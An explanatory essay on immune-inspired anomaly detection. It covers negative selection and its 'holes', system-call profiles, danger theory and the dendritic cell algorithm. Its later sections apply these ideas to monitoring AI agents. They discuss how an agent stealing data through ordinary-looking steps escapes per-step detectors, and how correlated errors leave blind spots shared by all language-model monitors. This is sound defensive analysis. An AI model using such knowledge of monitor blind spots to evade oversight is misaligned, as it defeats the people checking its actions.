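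Exact matching is impractical for longer strings, because each detector would match only one string and there are over four billion 32-bit strings alone. Forrest and colleagues count two strings as matching if they agree in at least r adjacent positions. For example, ABADCBAB and CAGDCBBA both have DCB in positions four to six, so they match if r is 3 or less. With a lower r, each detector matches more foreign strings, but it is also more likely to match self, in which case the program discards it.

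### What the detectors cost

How many detectors a file needs depends on how often two random strings match. If the alphabet has m symbols and the strings have length l, the probability of a match is

P<sub>M</sub> ≈ m<sup>−r</sup> [(l − r)(m − 1)/m + 1]

Here m<sup>−r</sup> is the chance that r particular positions all agree. The run of agreement can start at the first position, which accounts for the 1 in the brackets. It can also start at any of l − r later positions if it comes straight after a disagreement, which has probability (m − 1)/m. The formula is approximate because it counts a pair of strings twice if they share two separate runs. The error is large when r is small. Stibor points out that for 49-bit strings with r = 4, the formula gives a "probability" of 1.47. Forrest and colleagues used an exact formula where the approximation fails.

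A single detector misses a random foreign string with probability 1 − P<sub>M</sub>. If the detectors are independent, N<sub>R</sub> of them all miss it with probability P<sub>f</sub> = (1 − P<sub>M</sub>)<sup>N<sub>R</sub></sup>. Solving for the number of detectors gives

N<sub>R</sub> ≈ −ln P<sub>f</sub> / P<sub>M</sub>

The size of the file doesn't appear in this formula, so for a given matching rule the same number of detectors can protect a small file or a large one. The difficulty is finding them. A random string becomes a detector only if it fails to match every one of the N<sub>S</sub> self strings, which happens with probability (1 − P<sub>M</sub>)<sup>N<sub>S</sub></sup>. The program must therefore generate

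N<sub>R</sub> / (1 − P<sub>M</sub>)<sup>N<sub>S</sub></sup>

random strings, and this number grows exponentially with the file.

In their main experiment, Forrest and colleagues used 32-bit strings and r = 8, which makes P<sub>M</sub> about 0.05. To miss no more than one change in ten, the program needs 46 detectors. With 128 self strings, only about one random string in 730 survives the screening. In 1,000 trials, the program had to generate an average of 34,915 random strings, close to the predicted 33,561. The detectors caught 84.3% of changes, below the predicted 90.6%. *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection* (D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman, 1996) explains why predictions of this kind are too optimistic. As self grows, fewer strings survive and the survivors are more alike, so the detectors overlap and miss more foreign strings.

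With the same matching rule and 46 detectors, the formula gives these costs:

| Self strings | Protected data | Random strings to generate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 32 bytes | 69 |
| 64 | 256 bytes | 1,243 |
| 128 | 512 bytes | 33,561 |
| 256 | 1,024 bytes | about 24.5 million |
| 1,000 | 4,000 bytes | about 10<sup>24</sup> |

A computer testing a billion strings a second would need about 34 million years for the last row, where the protected data is roughly a page of plain text.

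Real files are easier to protect than the formula predicts, because it assumes that the self strings are random, while real programs contain repeated patterns. Forrest and colleagues also protected a small DOS program that had 655 self strings. With r = 9, the formula predicts that producing ten detectors would take about 100 million random strings, but the experiment needed only about 7,300. The ten detectors then caught a virus named Timid in all 100 trials, though Timid was an easy target because it adds 300 bytes to the file it infects. When the researchers changed a single instruction in another program, 50 detectors caught the change 38% of the time and 100 detectors caught it 76% of the time.

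A stricter matching rule also reduces the number of random strings the program has to generate. Forrest and colleagues show that this number is smallest when P<sub>M</sub> is about 1/N<sub>S</sub>. For 1,000 random self strings, this means raising r from 8 to 13, which cuts the number from 10<sup>24</sup> to about 6,500. But each detector then covers far fewer foreign strings, so the program needs about 1,800 detectors instead of 46. These detectors take up more room than the file they protect, and keeping a copy of the file would be simpler.

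An even simpler method is to keep a checksum, a short number computed from a file that almost always changes if the file does. Forrest and colleagues knew this but claimed their method had other advantages. Each computer could have its own set of detectors, so an attacker who evaded one set would not have evaded them all. Because generating detectors takes so much computation, an intruder who altered a file would also struggle to produce a new set to match it.

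D'haeseleer and colleagues found a faster way to make detectors. Their algorithm counts how many valid detectors contain each r-bit pattern at each position. These counts in effect number all the valid detectors, so the program can pick from them at random instead of guessing and discarding. Its running time grows in proportion to the file's size, not exponentially. However, the table of counts doubles in size each time r increases by one, which is manageable at r = 8 but makes the method unusable at r = 64.

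### Holes

Even a program with unlimited time could not make a detector for every foreign string. Suppose strings have three bits, r is 2, and self consists of 000 and 101. A valid detector can't begin with 00 or 10, or end in 00 or 01, because it would then match a self string in two adjacent positions. The only valid detectors are therefore 010, 011, 110 and 111.

No detector can catch the foreign string 001. It begins with 00 and ends in 01, so any detector that matched it would also match self, and the program would have discarded that detector. The same is true of 100, which begins with 10 and ends in 00. D'haeseleer and colleagues call such strings holes. They can arise whenever two self strings share a stretch of r − 1 bits. Here 000 and 101 share the 0 in the middle, and joining the front of one to the back of the other produces the two holes. A different matching rule would not necessarily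 help, since a companion paper, *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection: Theoretical Results*, proves that holes exist for a large class of rules.

An attacker can exploit holes by assembling the attack from pieces of self. Forrest and colleagues had already noted that their program would miss a virus built entirely from strings in the file it infects. They thought such a virus would be very hard to write, and suggested cutting the file into strings of a different length on each computer, so that fewer pieces would work on all of them.

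Yet a detector set without holes would also work badly. Nobody can record every normal string in advance, and any normal string missing from the record would set off a false alarm unless it fell in a hole. Stibor therefore argues that negative selection generalises from its examples through holes, and that their location is what matters. He tested this with 1,000 points clustered in one part of a square, encoding each point's horizontal and vertical positions in eight bits each. When r was between 8 and 11, the holes fell in and around the cluster, as they should. Below 8, a detector was too short to cover a whole coordinate, and the holes fell in places where no normal point belonged. Above 11, the detectors covered parts of the cluster and would have flagged normal points.

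A good value of r therefore depends on what the bits mean. Records that combine fields of different lengths, such as a computer's address and the type of service it is using, are awkward because one value of r may be too long for one field and too short for another. Hofmeyr, who worked with Forrest, had proposed shuffling the bits differently on each computer so that each would have different holes. Stibor found that random shuffling broke up the meaningful fields and scattered the holes across the whole square.

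### Tests on network traffic

A file rarely changes, so its record of self can be complete, but network traffic is much more varied. Kim and Bentley tested the algorithm on 15 to 20 minutes of recorded network connections in *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System* (2001). They described each connection by 33 fields, such as its duration and number of packets, and sorted the values of each field into at most ten groups. They defined self as one small category, 192 connections from inside the network to outside mail servers. They used 154 of these to screen detectors and kept 38 to measure false alarms.

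With r = 4, the formulas predicted that the program would need to generate only 955 random strings to catch 80% of attacks. The program ran for a day without finding one valid detector. Kim and Bentley then raised r to 9, which made detectors possible to find but very specific. Each detector took about 70 seconds to find, and they stopped at 1,000, after about 20 hours. The detectors flagged at most 16% of the connections in any of four simulated attacks, barely more than the 12.6% they flagged of the normal connections kept back for comparison. Kim and Bentley acknowledge that some of the attack recordings may have overlapped with normal traffic, which would have made the measured detection rates too low.

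The computing time is harder to excuse. Kim and Bentley calculated that catching 80% of attacks at r = 9 would take 643,775,165 detectors and about 1,429 years on their computer. The formula they cite gives about 71 million detectors for these settings, or about 160 years, which is still impractical for a fragment of 20 minutes' traffic. They concluded that negative selection should only filter out bad detectors, while a process modelled on clonal selection should produce good ones. This is also closer to how the body works, since the thymus removes dangerous T cells but doesn't adapt the remaining ones to a particular microbe.

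Hofmeyr had reported better results on network traffic with a much narrower description of self. He recorded only which two computers were communicating and which service they used. This keeps the strings short, but Kim and Bentley object that an intruder who misuses an ordinary connection will look normal. Stibor adds that even this description becomes unmanageable. A network of 254 computers that use 500 services on 254 outside servers could have over 32 million normal combinations. With Hofmeyr's settings, a program would have to generate about 10<sup>66,781</sup> random strings to find a single detector.

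In *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection defined over Hamming Shape-Space*, Stibor, Timmis and Eckert (2005) concluded that engineers had copied the principle too naively and that it was not applicable to detecting network intrusions. By then some researchers had switched from strings to numbers, treating each connection as a point in a space with one dimension per measurement, and detectors as balls that fill the space around the normal points. In *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?*, Stibor, Mohr and colleagues (2005) compared this version with a one-class support vector machine, a standard method that learns a boundary around examples of a single class. The support vector machine needed only normal examples, while negative selection also needed examples of attacks to reach high accuracy. This removes much of the appeal of negative selection, which was meant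 to catch attacks that nobody had seen.

Stibor's dissertation reports a larger test on a well-known collection of network connections, each described by 41 fields. He drew 20 samples, each with 9,727 normal connections and 39,256 attacks, and trained every method on the normal connections alone. At its best setting, negative selection detected 2.7% of the attacks. The one-class support vector machine detected about 99.8%, with false alarm rates between 0.05% and 5% depending on its setting. A statistical method that estimates how densely normal examples lie around a new point detected 99.9%.

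These figures overstate how well the two winning methods work. Stibor measured false alarms on the same normal connections he had used for training, so the rates could be much higher on new traffic. Almost 99% of the attacks in the full collection were also attempts to overwhelm a computer with traffic, which are relatively easy to spot. But negative selection performed poorly even on the same easy test.

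Negative selection failed because the normal points occupied a tiny part of the 41-dimensional space, and the detectors had to fill the rest. Ball-shaped detectors do this poorly in high dimensions, where most of a cube's volume lies in its many corners, so even an enormous ball leaves most of the cube uncovered. The program estimated its coverage by sampling and stopped far too early, after making an average of 1.4 detectors. Negative selection did well on data from 150 iris flowers, with only four measurements each. Stibor concluded that describing normal data directly makes more sense than filling the space around it.

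### Detecting without a list of detectors

Elberfeld and Textor answered part of this criticism in 2009. In *Efficient Algorithms for String-Based Negative Selection*, they showed that a program can represent all valid detectors in compressed form without generating them one by one, so the time required grows as a power of the input's size instead of exponentially. In 2011, in *Negative selection algorithms on strings with efficient training and linear-time classification*, they made the time needed to check a new string proportional to its length.

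A simpler kind of detector, the r-chunk, checks r adjacent positions at one fixed place and ignores the rest of the string. A chunk is valid if no self string has its pattern at that place. A program can count the valid chunks that match a new string by sliding a window of length r along it and counting the patterns that never occur at the same place in self. If the self strings are 000 and 101 and r = 2, the string 111 scores 2, because no self string begins or ends with 11. Textor, in *Negative Selection Algorithms*, uses these counts to measure how abnormal a string is, so the user can choose how high a score should raise an alarm.

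This removes the exponential computation, but it also makes the method look rather ordinary, because the program is checking new data against a record of normal patterns, much as Stibor recommended. The holes also remain: the string 001 still scores 0, because both of its two-bit patterns occur in self. Someone must still choose r, and the program still learns only from the sample of normal strings it receives.

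The improvements to the method do not show that it detects attacks better than its rivals. *A comparative study of negative selection based anomaly detection in sequence data* (Textor, 2012) was the first evaluation of the efficient algorithms, on 14 data sets. *Weighted Negative Selection* (Lucassen, 2022), a bachelor's thesis, cites earlier research as showing that negative selection can compete with other methods. The failures on network traffic show that a method's biological origin does not guarantee good performance, but they do not prove that negative selection can never work.

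### When normal keeps changing

The thymus can screen T cells because the body's own proteins change little and microbes rarely get in to disrupt the screening. The computer version by Forrest and colleagues likewise needed the protected strings to be fairly stable, and uncorrupted when the program generated its detectors. Few of a society's records of normal life meet either condition, and AI is making existing records go out of date faster.

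A bank might try to catch malicious AI agents by learning how customers normally use their accounts. If it made its record before customers had agents, it will flag an honest agent that compares hundreds of prices and pays a bill at three in the morning. As more customers adopt agents, false alarms will rise even if fraud doesn't. The bank can make a new record from recent activity, but some of that activity may be fraudulent. Negative selection would then discard every detector that matches the fraud, because the record counts it as self, and a better algorithm won't fix a mistake in the record.

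Nouri's defensive models would also learn what is normal, so training them involves the same choice between an old record and a contaminated one. The choice is especially hard for a company that makes DNA to order. Researchers order new sequences because their work is new, so an unfamiliar order is weak evidence of a weapon.

Holes have a social counterpart too. A fraudulent message can consist entirely of sentences that honest people write every day, and an AI agent that steals data may only open files and send messages, as its job requires. A detector that examines each step separately will find nothing foreign. Examining longer sequences helps, as raising r does, but there are far more possible sequences than steps, so the record of normal behaviour will contain a smaller share of the legitimate ones, and more harmless behaviour will set off alarms.

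Negative selection suits things that people can list completely and change only on purpose, such as the software on a power station's controllers or the tools an AI agent is allowed to use. But a checksum or a list of approved actions will usually do the same job with less effort. Elsewhere, most new things will be harmless, like most foreign bacteria in the gut. Some immunologists doubt that even the body relies mainly on detecting what is foreign. They propose danger theory instead, in which the immune system responds to signs of damage.

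## Detecting abnormal behaviour and signs of damage

Negative selection is meant to cover everything foreign. A defender can instead record how a system normally behaves and look for departures from that, or look for harm without first deciding what is foreign. Researchers have built software for both approaches, modelled on the immune system.

### Recording how a program behaves

Forrest's group at the University of New Mexico soon moved from files to running programs, because code on a disk does no damage until a computer runs it. A running program must go through the operating system to open a file or send data, and each such request is a system call. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) proposed that short sequences of these calls could define a program's self.

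They watched privileged programs, which have access that ordinary users lack, so an intruder who subverts one can take over the computer. These programs also do a few jobs repeatedly, whereas people change their habits. Earlier systems that tracked users had a reputation for false alarms.

Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, give a small example. A program makes seven calls, of which "mmap" loads a file into memory:

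open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap

The monitor ignores details such as which file the program opens. With a window of three calls, it moves along the list one call at a time and stores each new sequence:

- open, read, mmap
- read, mmap, mmap
- mmap, mmap, open
- mmap, open, read

The fifth window repeats the first sequence, so the profile contains four distinct sequences. If the sixth call on a later run is mmap instead of read, two of the five windows ("mmap, open, mmap" and "open, mmap, mmap") are missing from the profile, a mismatch rate of 40%. For each unknown sequence, the monitor also finds the most similar one in the profile and counts the positions where they differ. In this example, both unknown sequences differ in one position. The user decides how large a difference should raise an alarm.

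The profile lists self directly, so nobody has to generate random detectors. But the method would be useless if normal behaviour varied too much. To measure how much it varied, Hofmeyr and colleagues sent 112 test messages through sendmail, a complicated program that delivers email. Sendmail made over 1.5 million system calls, but these contained only 1,318 different sequences of ten calls, out of about 10<sup>17</sup> that the 53 kinds of call it used could have formed.

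The researchers then staged five successful break-ins through three programs. In four of them, the strangest sequence differed from every normal one in at least half its positions. The fifth produced a much weaker signal, with as few as seven unknown sequences and a largest difference of two positions in ten. The researchers tried sequence lengths from 2 to 30 and found that six calls were enough to detect every attack, while longer sequences helped little.

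Attacks are usually brief, so averaging over a long period can hide them. In the 1996 experiments, only 0.3% to 5.3% of a program's behaviour during a successful attack was abnormal. But the abnormal calls came in bursts, which a monitor can detect by checking short stretches of activity one at a time.

### Normal at one site, abnormal at another

Hofmeyr and colleagues also recorded a printing program in everyday use on 77 computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one at the University of New Mexico, all running the same operating system. Only 29% of the six-call sequences in MIT's profile also appeared in New Mexico's, so each site would need its own profile. As with separate sets of detectors, having different profiles makes it harder to reuse an attack from one site at the other. When the researchers attacked the printing program, almost the same sequences were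 abnormal under both profiles. A site could therefore store those sequences as a signature and share it.

After learning from 700 print jobs, the monitor raised about one false alarm per 100 further jobs, or two a day at MIT. Learning from 1,400 jobs halved the rate. These figures are optimistic because the researchers had only one attack on the printing program and chose the threshold that gave the fewest false alarms while still catching it. A threshold that also caught fainter attacks might produce many more false alarms.

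Some of the alarms came from faults or harmless but unusual activity rather than break-ins. In one test, the monitor learned from the first 700 print jobs and raised six alarms on the next 2,066. Three came from a computer that lacked a file it needed to reach the printer, so those documents probably never printed. The other three came from people printing through a shortcut to a file, which is unusual but harmless. The 1996 monitor also flagged two email accounts forwarding the same message to each other in a loop. An administrator would want to know about the missing file and the loop, but someone who treats every alarm as a break-in will waste time.

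The method also misses some attacks. An intruder with a stolen password may use programs in normal ways, and a program makes the same call whether it opens the right file or the wrong one. Attackers also learned to disguise their attacks as normal sequences of calls. In *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji describe a later system that also checked the details of each call. It detected more attacks but ran four to ten times more slowly.

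Another option is to work out from a program's code everything it could do, and raise an alarm only if it does something else. This produces no false alarms, but it misses attacks that use a legitimate feature hardly anyone needs, such as a debugging mode that somebody forgot to turn off. A profile of usual behaviour covers less than the program is able to do, so it can catch those attacks but also produces false alarms.

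### Monitoring AI agents for unusual conduct

An AI agent leaves a similar record when it uses tools. An agent that pays invoices might read an invoice, look up the supplier and send the money, thousands of times a month. If it suddenly started searching the staff directory and creating user accounts, comparing those actions with a profile of its usual sequences would reveal the change at once. Detecting the change wouldn't require understanding the agent's reasoning or why its behaviour had changed.

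A general-purpose assistant is much harder to profile. It may plan a holiday and then repair a database, so its behaviour is more like a person's than a printing program's. A profile broad enough to cover all its ordinary work would catch little, and a narrower one would raise false alarms. The MIT comparison also suggests that an agent's developer couldn't ship one profile to every customer. Each customer would have to record its own, and probably record it again whenever the developer changed the underlying model.

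Details also matter more for agents. The invoice agent takes the same three steps whether the money goes to the supplier or to a thief. A monitor must check the recipient to catch the theft, but new suppliers appear all the time.

Few measurements exist for current AI systems, and one of the more relevant sets comes from chatbots rather than agents. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes seven layers of defence for chatbots that answer questions about government services. Patil simulated four of the layers on 1,436 scenarios, including published collections of harmful requests. The four layers detected 72.9% of attacks and flagged 13.8% of harmless cases. At these rates, if one conversation in a thousand were an attack, only about one alarm in 190 would be real.

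Patil reduces the false alarm rate to 2.9% by flagging doubtful cases instead of blocking them. This spares many users a refusal, but the detector is no more accurate, and somebody still has to review the flagged cases or decide to ignore them. The system caught every simulated attack that escalated gradually over a conversation, which supports looking at sequences of messages instead of single ones. But it detected only 47% of attacks in one public collection, compared with 70% in similar scenarios that Patil wrote himself.

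These results provide little evidence about immune-inspired detection in particular. The paper's abstract counts an immune-inspired layer among the four in the simulation, but one of its tables lists that layer as only proposed. The results do suggest how far a detector can fall short of the accuracy it would need when attacks are rare.

### Danger theory

A monitor that looks for departures from normal can't distinguish what is harmful from what is merely new. The immunologist Polly Matzinger thought her field had been making a similar mistake about the body. *An Innate Sense of Danger* (Matzinger, 2002) lists things the immune system should attack if it attacks everything foreign, including food, gut bacteria and a fetus. The immune system normally tolerates all of these, as well as the new proteins that the body makes at puberty and that a breast makes when it first produces milk.

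Polly Matzinger's danger theory holds that the immune system responds when tissue is stressed or destroyed. Distressed cells release alarm signals, which activate dendritic cells and other cells that display antigens to T cells. Without this activation, the body doesn't begin a response to a new antigen, however foreign it is. The immune system therefore tolerates food and gut bacteria as long as they do no damage.

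Many damage signals are molecules, such as ATP, that healthy cells normally keep inside, according to *DAMPs, PAMPs, and Alarmins*. Cells that die of injury burst and spill these molecules, while cells that die in the body's routine turnover usually keep them sealed in. Uric acid may be one such signal, because injured cells release it and it strengthens the response of T cells to an antigen injected with it.

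Both Janeway and Matzinger built on an older idea, that a T cell needs a second signal as well as a matching antigen. Janeway thought that molecules typical of microbes set off this signal, while Matzinger thought that injured tissue did. So only Matzinger predicts a response to an injury without microbes, and only Janeway predicts one to a microbe that does no damage. Pradeu and Cooper (2012), in *The danger theory*, cite evidence of both kinds of response. Inflammation occurs without microbes in gout, for example, and some microbial molecules provoke a response without any damage. The body seems to respond to both microbial molecules and damage, so danger theory is unlikely to be the single rule behind all immunity.

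Pradeu and Cooper raise other objections. Matzinger attributed transplant rejection to damage from surgery, but surgeons also cut tissue when they graft a patient's own skin, which the body doesn't reject. The body also responds to gut bacteria continually, under tight control, rather than simply ignoring them. Immune responses themselves damage tissue, so if damage alone were enough to start one, each response would set off another. An automated defence could get into the same loop if it shut down a network and treated the resulting outage as a sign that the attack was spreading.

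For an engineer, the most important objection is that "danger" is vague. If any immune response counts as proof that the body sensed danger, no evidence could disprove the theory. Pradeu and Cooper prefer "damage", which scientists can measure, but someone still has to decide which measurements count. *A Review on Immune-Inspired Node Fault Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* observes that distinguishing danger from its absence is difficult in much the same way as distinguishing self from nonself.

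### The dendritic cell algorithm

Danger theory gave computer scientists another mechanism to copy. When a computer shows signs of trouble, dozens of programs may be running, and the dendritic cell algorithm tries to work out which is responsible. It receives a stream of suspects, such as the name of each program whenever it acts, and a stream of signals about the computer as a whole. Greensmith, Twycross and Aickelin (2006), in *Dendritic Cells for Anomaly Detection*, use three main types of signal:

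- **PAMP signals** rise with definite signs of trouble. The name is short for "pathogen-associated molecular pattern".
- **Danger signals** rise with possible signs of trouble, such as unusually heavy traffic.
- **Safe signals** rise when the computer is behaving steadily, and they count against the other two.

An optional inflammation signal amplifies all three. A person who knows the system decides which measurement belongs to which type.

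The algorithm creates a population of artificial cells. Each cell collects suspects and keeps two running totals. The exposure total measures how much signal of any type the cell has received. The damage total rises with PAMP and danger signals and falls with safe ones. When the exposure total reaches the cell's limit, the cell attaches its damage total to every suspect it has collected and starts again. Cells have different limits, so the periods they cover vary in length.

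The simplified version in *The Dendritic Cell Algorithm for Intrusion Detection* (Gu, Greensmith and Aickelin, 2013) works this way. A suspect's final score is the average of all the damage totals attached to it. In the 2006 version, each cell instead labels its suspects as dangerous or safe, and a suspect's score is the share of its labels that are "dangerous".

For a small example, let P, D and S stand for the three signals, and borrow two sets of weights from the 2006 paper:

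exposure = 2P + D + 2S

damage = 2P + D − 3S

(The 2006 formula also divides by the sum of the weights, but that sum is zero for damage, so this example follows the later version and leaves out the division.) One program copies files for two seconds, and then another scans the network for two seconds.

| Second | Active program | P | D | S | Added exposure | Added damage |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
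| 1 | Copier | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | −10 |
| 2 | Copier | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | −10 |
| 3 | Scanner | 4 | 6 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 | Scanner | 4 | 6 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

Suppose two cells each collect the active program's name once a second. A cell with a limit of 10 reports every second, so it gives the copier a score of −10 twice and the scanner a score of 14 twice. A cell with a limit of 40 reports only after the fourth second, when its exposure is 48 and its damage total is −10 − 10 + 14 + 14 = 8. It has collected each program's name twice, so it gives all four observations a score of 8.

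The copier's average is (−10 − 10 + 8 + 8) / 4 = −1, and the scanner's is (14 + 14 + 8 + 8) / 4 = 11. With an alarm threshold of zero, the algorithm correctly flags only the scanner. If both cells had a limit of 40, each program would score 8, and the algorithm would wrongly flag the copier too because it ran shortly before the trouble began.

### What the tests found

Greensmith and colleagues tried a real version of this problem. They scanned over 1,000 network addresses from one computer, waited 30 seconds and then copied a file to another machine. The PAMP signal was the number of error messages from addresses where no computer answered, and the danger signal was the number of packets sent per second. Across four set-ups, an average of 80% to 91% of the scanning program's labels were "dangerous", compared with 18% to 43% of the copying program's. The separation was clear, but the two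 programs never ran at the same time, which made it much easier to tell which was responsible.

In the same paper, the algorithm classified 700 records from a standard two-class set of breast cancer data. When all the records of one class came before the other, it misclassified 57, or 8%. When the researchers put half of the smaller class at each end, it misclassified 133, or 19%. In random order, it misclassified 349, or 50%. Putting every record in the larger class would have produced only 240 errors. The paper doesn't divide the algorithm's errors into misses and false alarms.

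The order matters because each cell adds up signals over time, so a record's classification depends partly on the records around it. The settings matter too, since the 133 errors fell to 4 when cells collected each record once instead of ten times. The algorithm can therefore do well when trouble comes in long stretches and its cells keep pace with the data. On a busy computer, where harmful and harmless programs alternate many times a second, it may do no better than guessing.

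In 2009 Stibor and colleagues found that the algorithm behaves much like a linear classifier, one of the simplest tools in machine learning. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The damage formula above is a weighted sum of this kind. Gu and colleagues, who include the algorithm's chief inventor, acknowledge that theoretical analysis implied the 2006 version was "simply an ensemble linear classifier", meaning a group of linear classifiers working together, and that this contradicted some earlier claims about how the algorithm worked. A later version without most of the random steps performed no worse.

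This limits what the algorithm can recognise. Heavy traffic on an office network may be normal by day and suspicious at night, while light traffic is normal at night and a sign of an outage by day. No fixed weights for traffic and time of day can get all four cases right. An engineer could combine the two measurements into a better signal beforehand, but that leaves the hard part to the engineer. The original algorithm doesn't learn what damage looks like either, since people choose its signals and weights. Its advantage over a simple classifier is that it can connect trouble in the whole system with the suspects that were active at the time.

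### Watching for damage from AI

Society already collects many signs of damage. Banks record fraud losses, network operators record outages, and doctors report unusual clusters of illness. Monitoring these would avoid some of the problems with profiles of normal behaviour. An honest AI agent that pays a bill at three in the morning would not raise an alarm, because nobody would lose money. A bank would notice a new kind of fraud from customers' complaints without needing to know whether the thief had used an AI model, or which one.

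Finding the cause would still take work. An outage could come from an attack, a storm or a faulty software update, and thousands of agents may have been active when it began. Blaming whatever was running at the time could repeat the copier's problem on a national scale. Investigators would need records of what each agent did, and ideally a way to suspend individual agents and see whether the trouble stops.

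Damage signals are most useful when harm builds up in small steps. Suppose a thief uses AI agents to steal $100 from each of 10,000 customers, spread evenly over ten days. If complaints lead the bank to stop the thefts after two days, it prevents $800,000 of the $1 million loss. If the agents instead take the $1 million from one account in a single transfer, the first complaint comes after all the damage is done, and the bank can only try to get the money back.

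Infections from a biological weapon spread quickly but are reported late. If infections double every three days and each takes ten days to be reported, about ten people are infected for every reported case. An alarm can still prevent later infections, which may save many lives, but it comes too late for the people already infected. If an AI agent permanently deletes a hospital's only copy of its records, an alarm afterwards has no further harm of that kind to prevent.

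Some serious harms give no signal when they happen. A thief who copies a company's AI model leaves the original working, and a person who obtains instructions for a weapon has not yet hurt anyone. The damage appears only when somebody uses the model or the instructions. Gu and colleagues say that even 100% accuracy is meaningless if detection comes too late to defend the system. They propose analysing data in shorter segments to get results sooner, but warn that segments that are too short can cause false alarms.

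Defenders can also gain time by watching for signs that come before the damage. In the network scan, for example, the error messages from unused addresses hurt nobody, but such messages often mean that someone is looking for a computer to attack. However, the earlier a sign appears, the more innocent explanations it has. Administrators scan their own networks, and researchers order DNA from dangerous organisms to develop vaccines. Defenders who watch for early signs therefore face the same problem of false alarms as those who monitor for unusual behaviour.

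## Spreading detection over many watchers

An immune system's lymphocytes respond to the cells around them without central control. In *Immunity by Design*, Hofmeyr and Forrest argued that engineers should copy this arrangement. The failure of one part can't disable the rest, and a few wrong decisions do little harm. The body also keeps replacing its cells, so bad detectors disappear and the gaps in its coverage keep moving.

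Differences between people add protection. The molecules that display protein fragments to T cells come in many types, and each person has about ten of them. The Epstein-Barr virus has evolved fragments that some types can't hold. People with those types are vulnerable to it, but other people's T cells may still detect the virus.

Immune cells exchange signals, such as cytokines, but none needs complete information. In *An Immunological Model of Distributed Detection and Its Application to Computer Security* (1999), Hofmeyr showed mathematically that a large detection system whose parts must share their memories is always less robust than one whose parts work alone. A detector that relies on another's records fails when the other does. But detectors working alone can't combine clues that mean little separately.

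### Ten monitors with one blind spot

One reason to use many imperfect detectors is that together they can miss far fewer threats than any one of them would alone. If each of n detectors misses a threat with probability p, and their misses are independent, they all miss it with probability p<sup>n</sup>. Ten such detectors that each miss 10% of threats would together miss one in ten billion.

Now suppose that 5% of threats fall in a blind spot that all ten monitors share. Each monitor still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining threats (5 in every 95). The share of threats that n monitors all miss is then

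0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053<sup>n</sup>

| Monitors | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a shared blind spot |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.00% |

The second monitor catches nearly all the missed threats that extra monitors can catch, and the other eight add almost nothing. Testing the monitors one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because each catches 90% of threats in both cases.

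The 5% figure also holds only if threats arrive at random. Attackers who find the blind spot will aim for it every time, and all ten monitors will miss everything they send.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

Developers often use several language models to check another model's work, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. Each model read the same 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people.

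Each of the nine models got 28% to 36% of the pairs wrong. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

Kohli converts this overlap into an equivalent number of independent votes:

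n<sub>eff</sub> = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the nine models are worth 2.18 independent ones. As k grows, this number approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so a group of any size with the same average correlation would be worth fewer than three independent models.

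Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed about, so some of these "errors" are disputes about language. But the nine models were equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. People's judgements overlapped too, though less than the models' did.

If any single alarm triggers a response, the defence misses a threat only when every model misses it, so a majority vote is also the wrong test. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports results for 15 models answering multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet all 15 models failed on only 1.6% of the questions.

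That 1.6% is probably too low, because some model may guess correctly when there are only a few options. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found almost no multiple-choice questions that all of them got wrong, but they did all fail some open-ended mathematics and programming questions. They also all failed some questions in one science set when they had to write their own answers, though almost none when the same set was multiple-choice. Estimates based on the correlation between pairs of models understated how often all of them failed by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. A defender who checks monitors only in pairs may therefore be much too confident in the full set.

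Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced a connection between the models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) adds weaker evidence that GPT and Claude models share some confident errors. One comparison had only 12 shared errors, so chance could explain the overlap.

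None of these experiments tested models watching for attacks, and the overlap there could be larger or smaller. But they give little reason to treat monitors as independent just because different companies made them. Monitors are more likely to be independent if they examine different evidence. One might read an AI agent's messages, another check the payments it makes, and a third count complaints from customers. If a message fools every language model, the monitor checking payments may still detect that money is missing from an account.

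### False alarms add up too

Every extra monitor adds false alarms. If 100 independent monitors each flag 1% of harmless cases, the chance that at least one flags a given harmless case is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

Defenders can reduce these alarms by acting only when several monitors agree, but they will then miss more threats. The table shows this tradeoff for three independent monitors that each miss 10% of threats and flag 1% of harmless cases.

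| Monitors that must agree | Threats missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any one | 0.1% | 2.97% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two out of three monitors to agree before raising an alarm produces fewer missed attacks and fewer false alarms than relying on a single monitor, but shared errors remove much of this advantage. If every monitor mistakes a security researcher's experiment for an attack, asking a second or third monitor won't clear the researcher. In Kohli's experiment, even the answers on which all nine models agreed were right only 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

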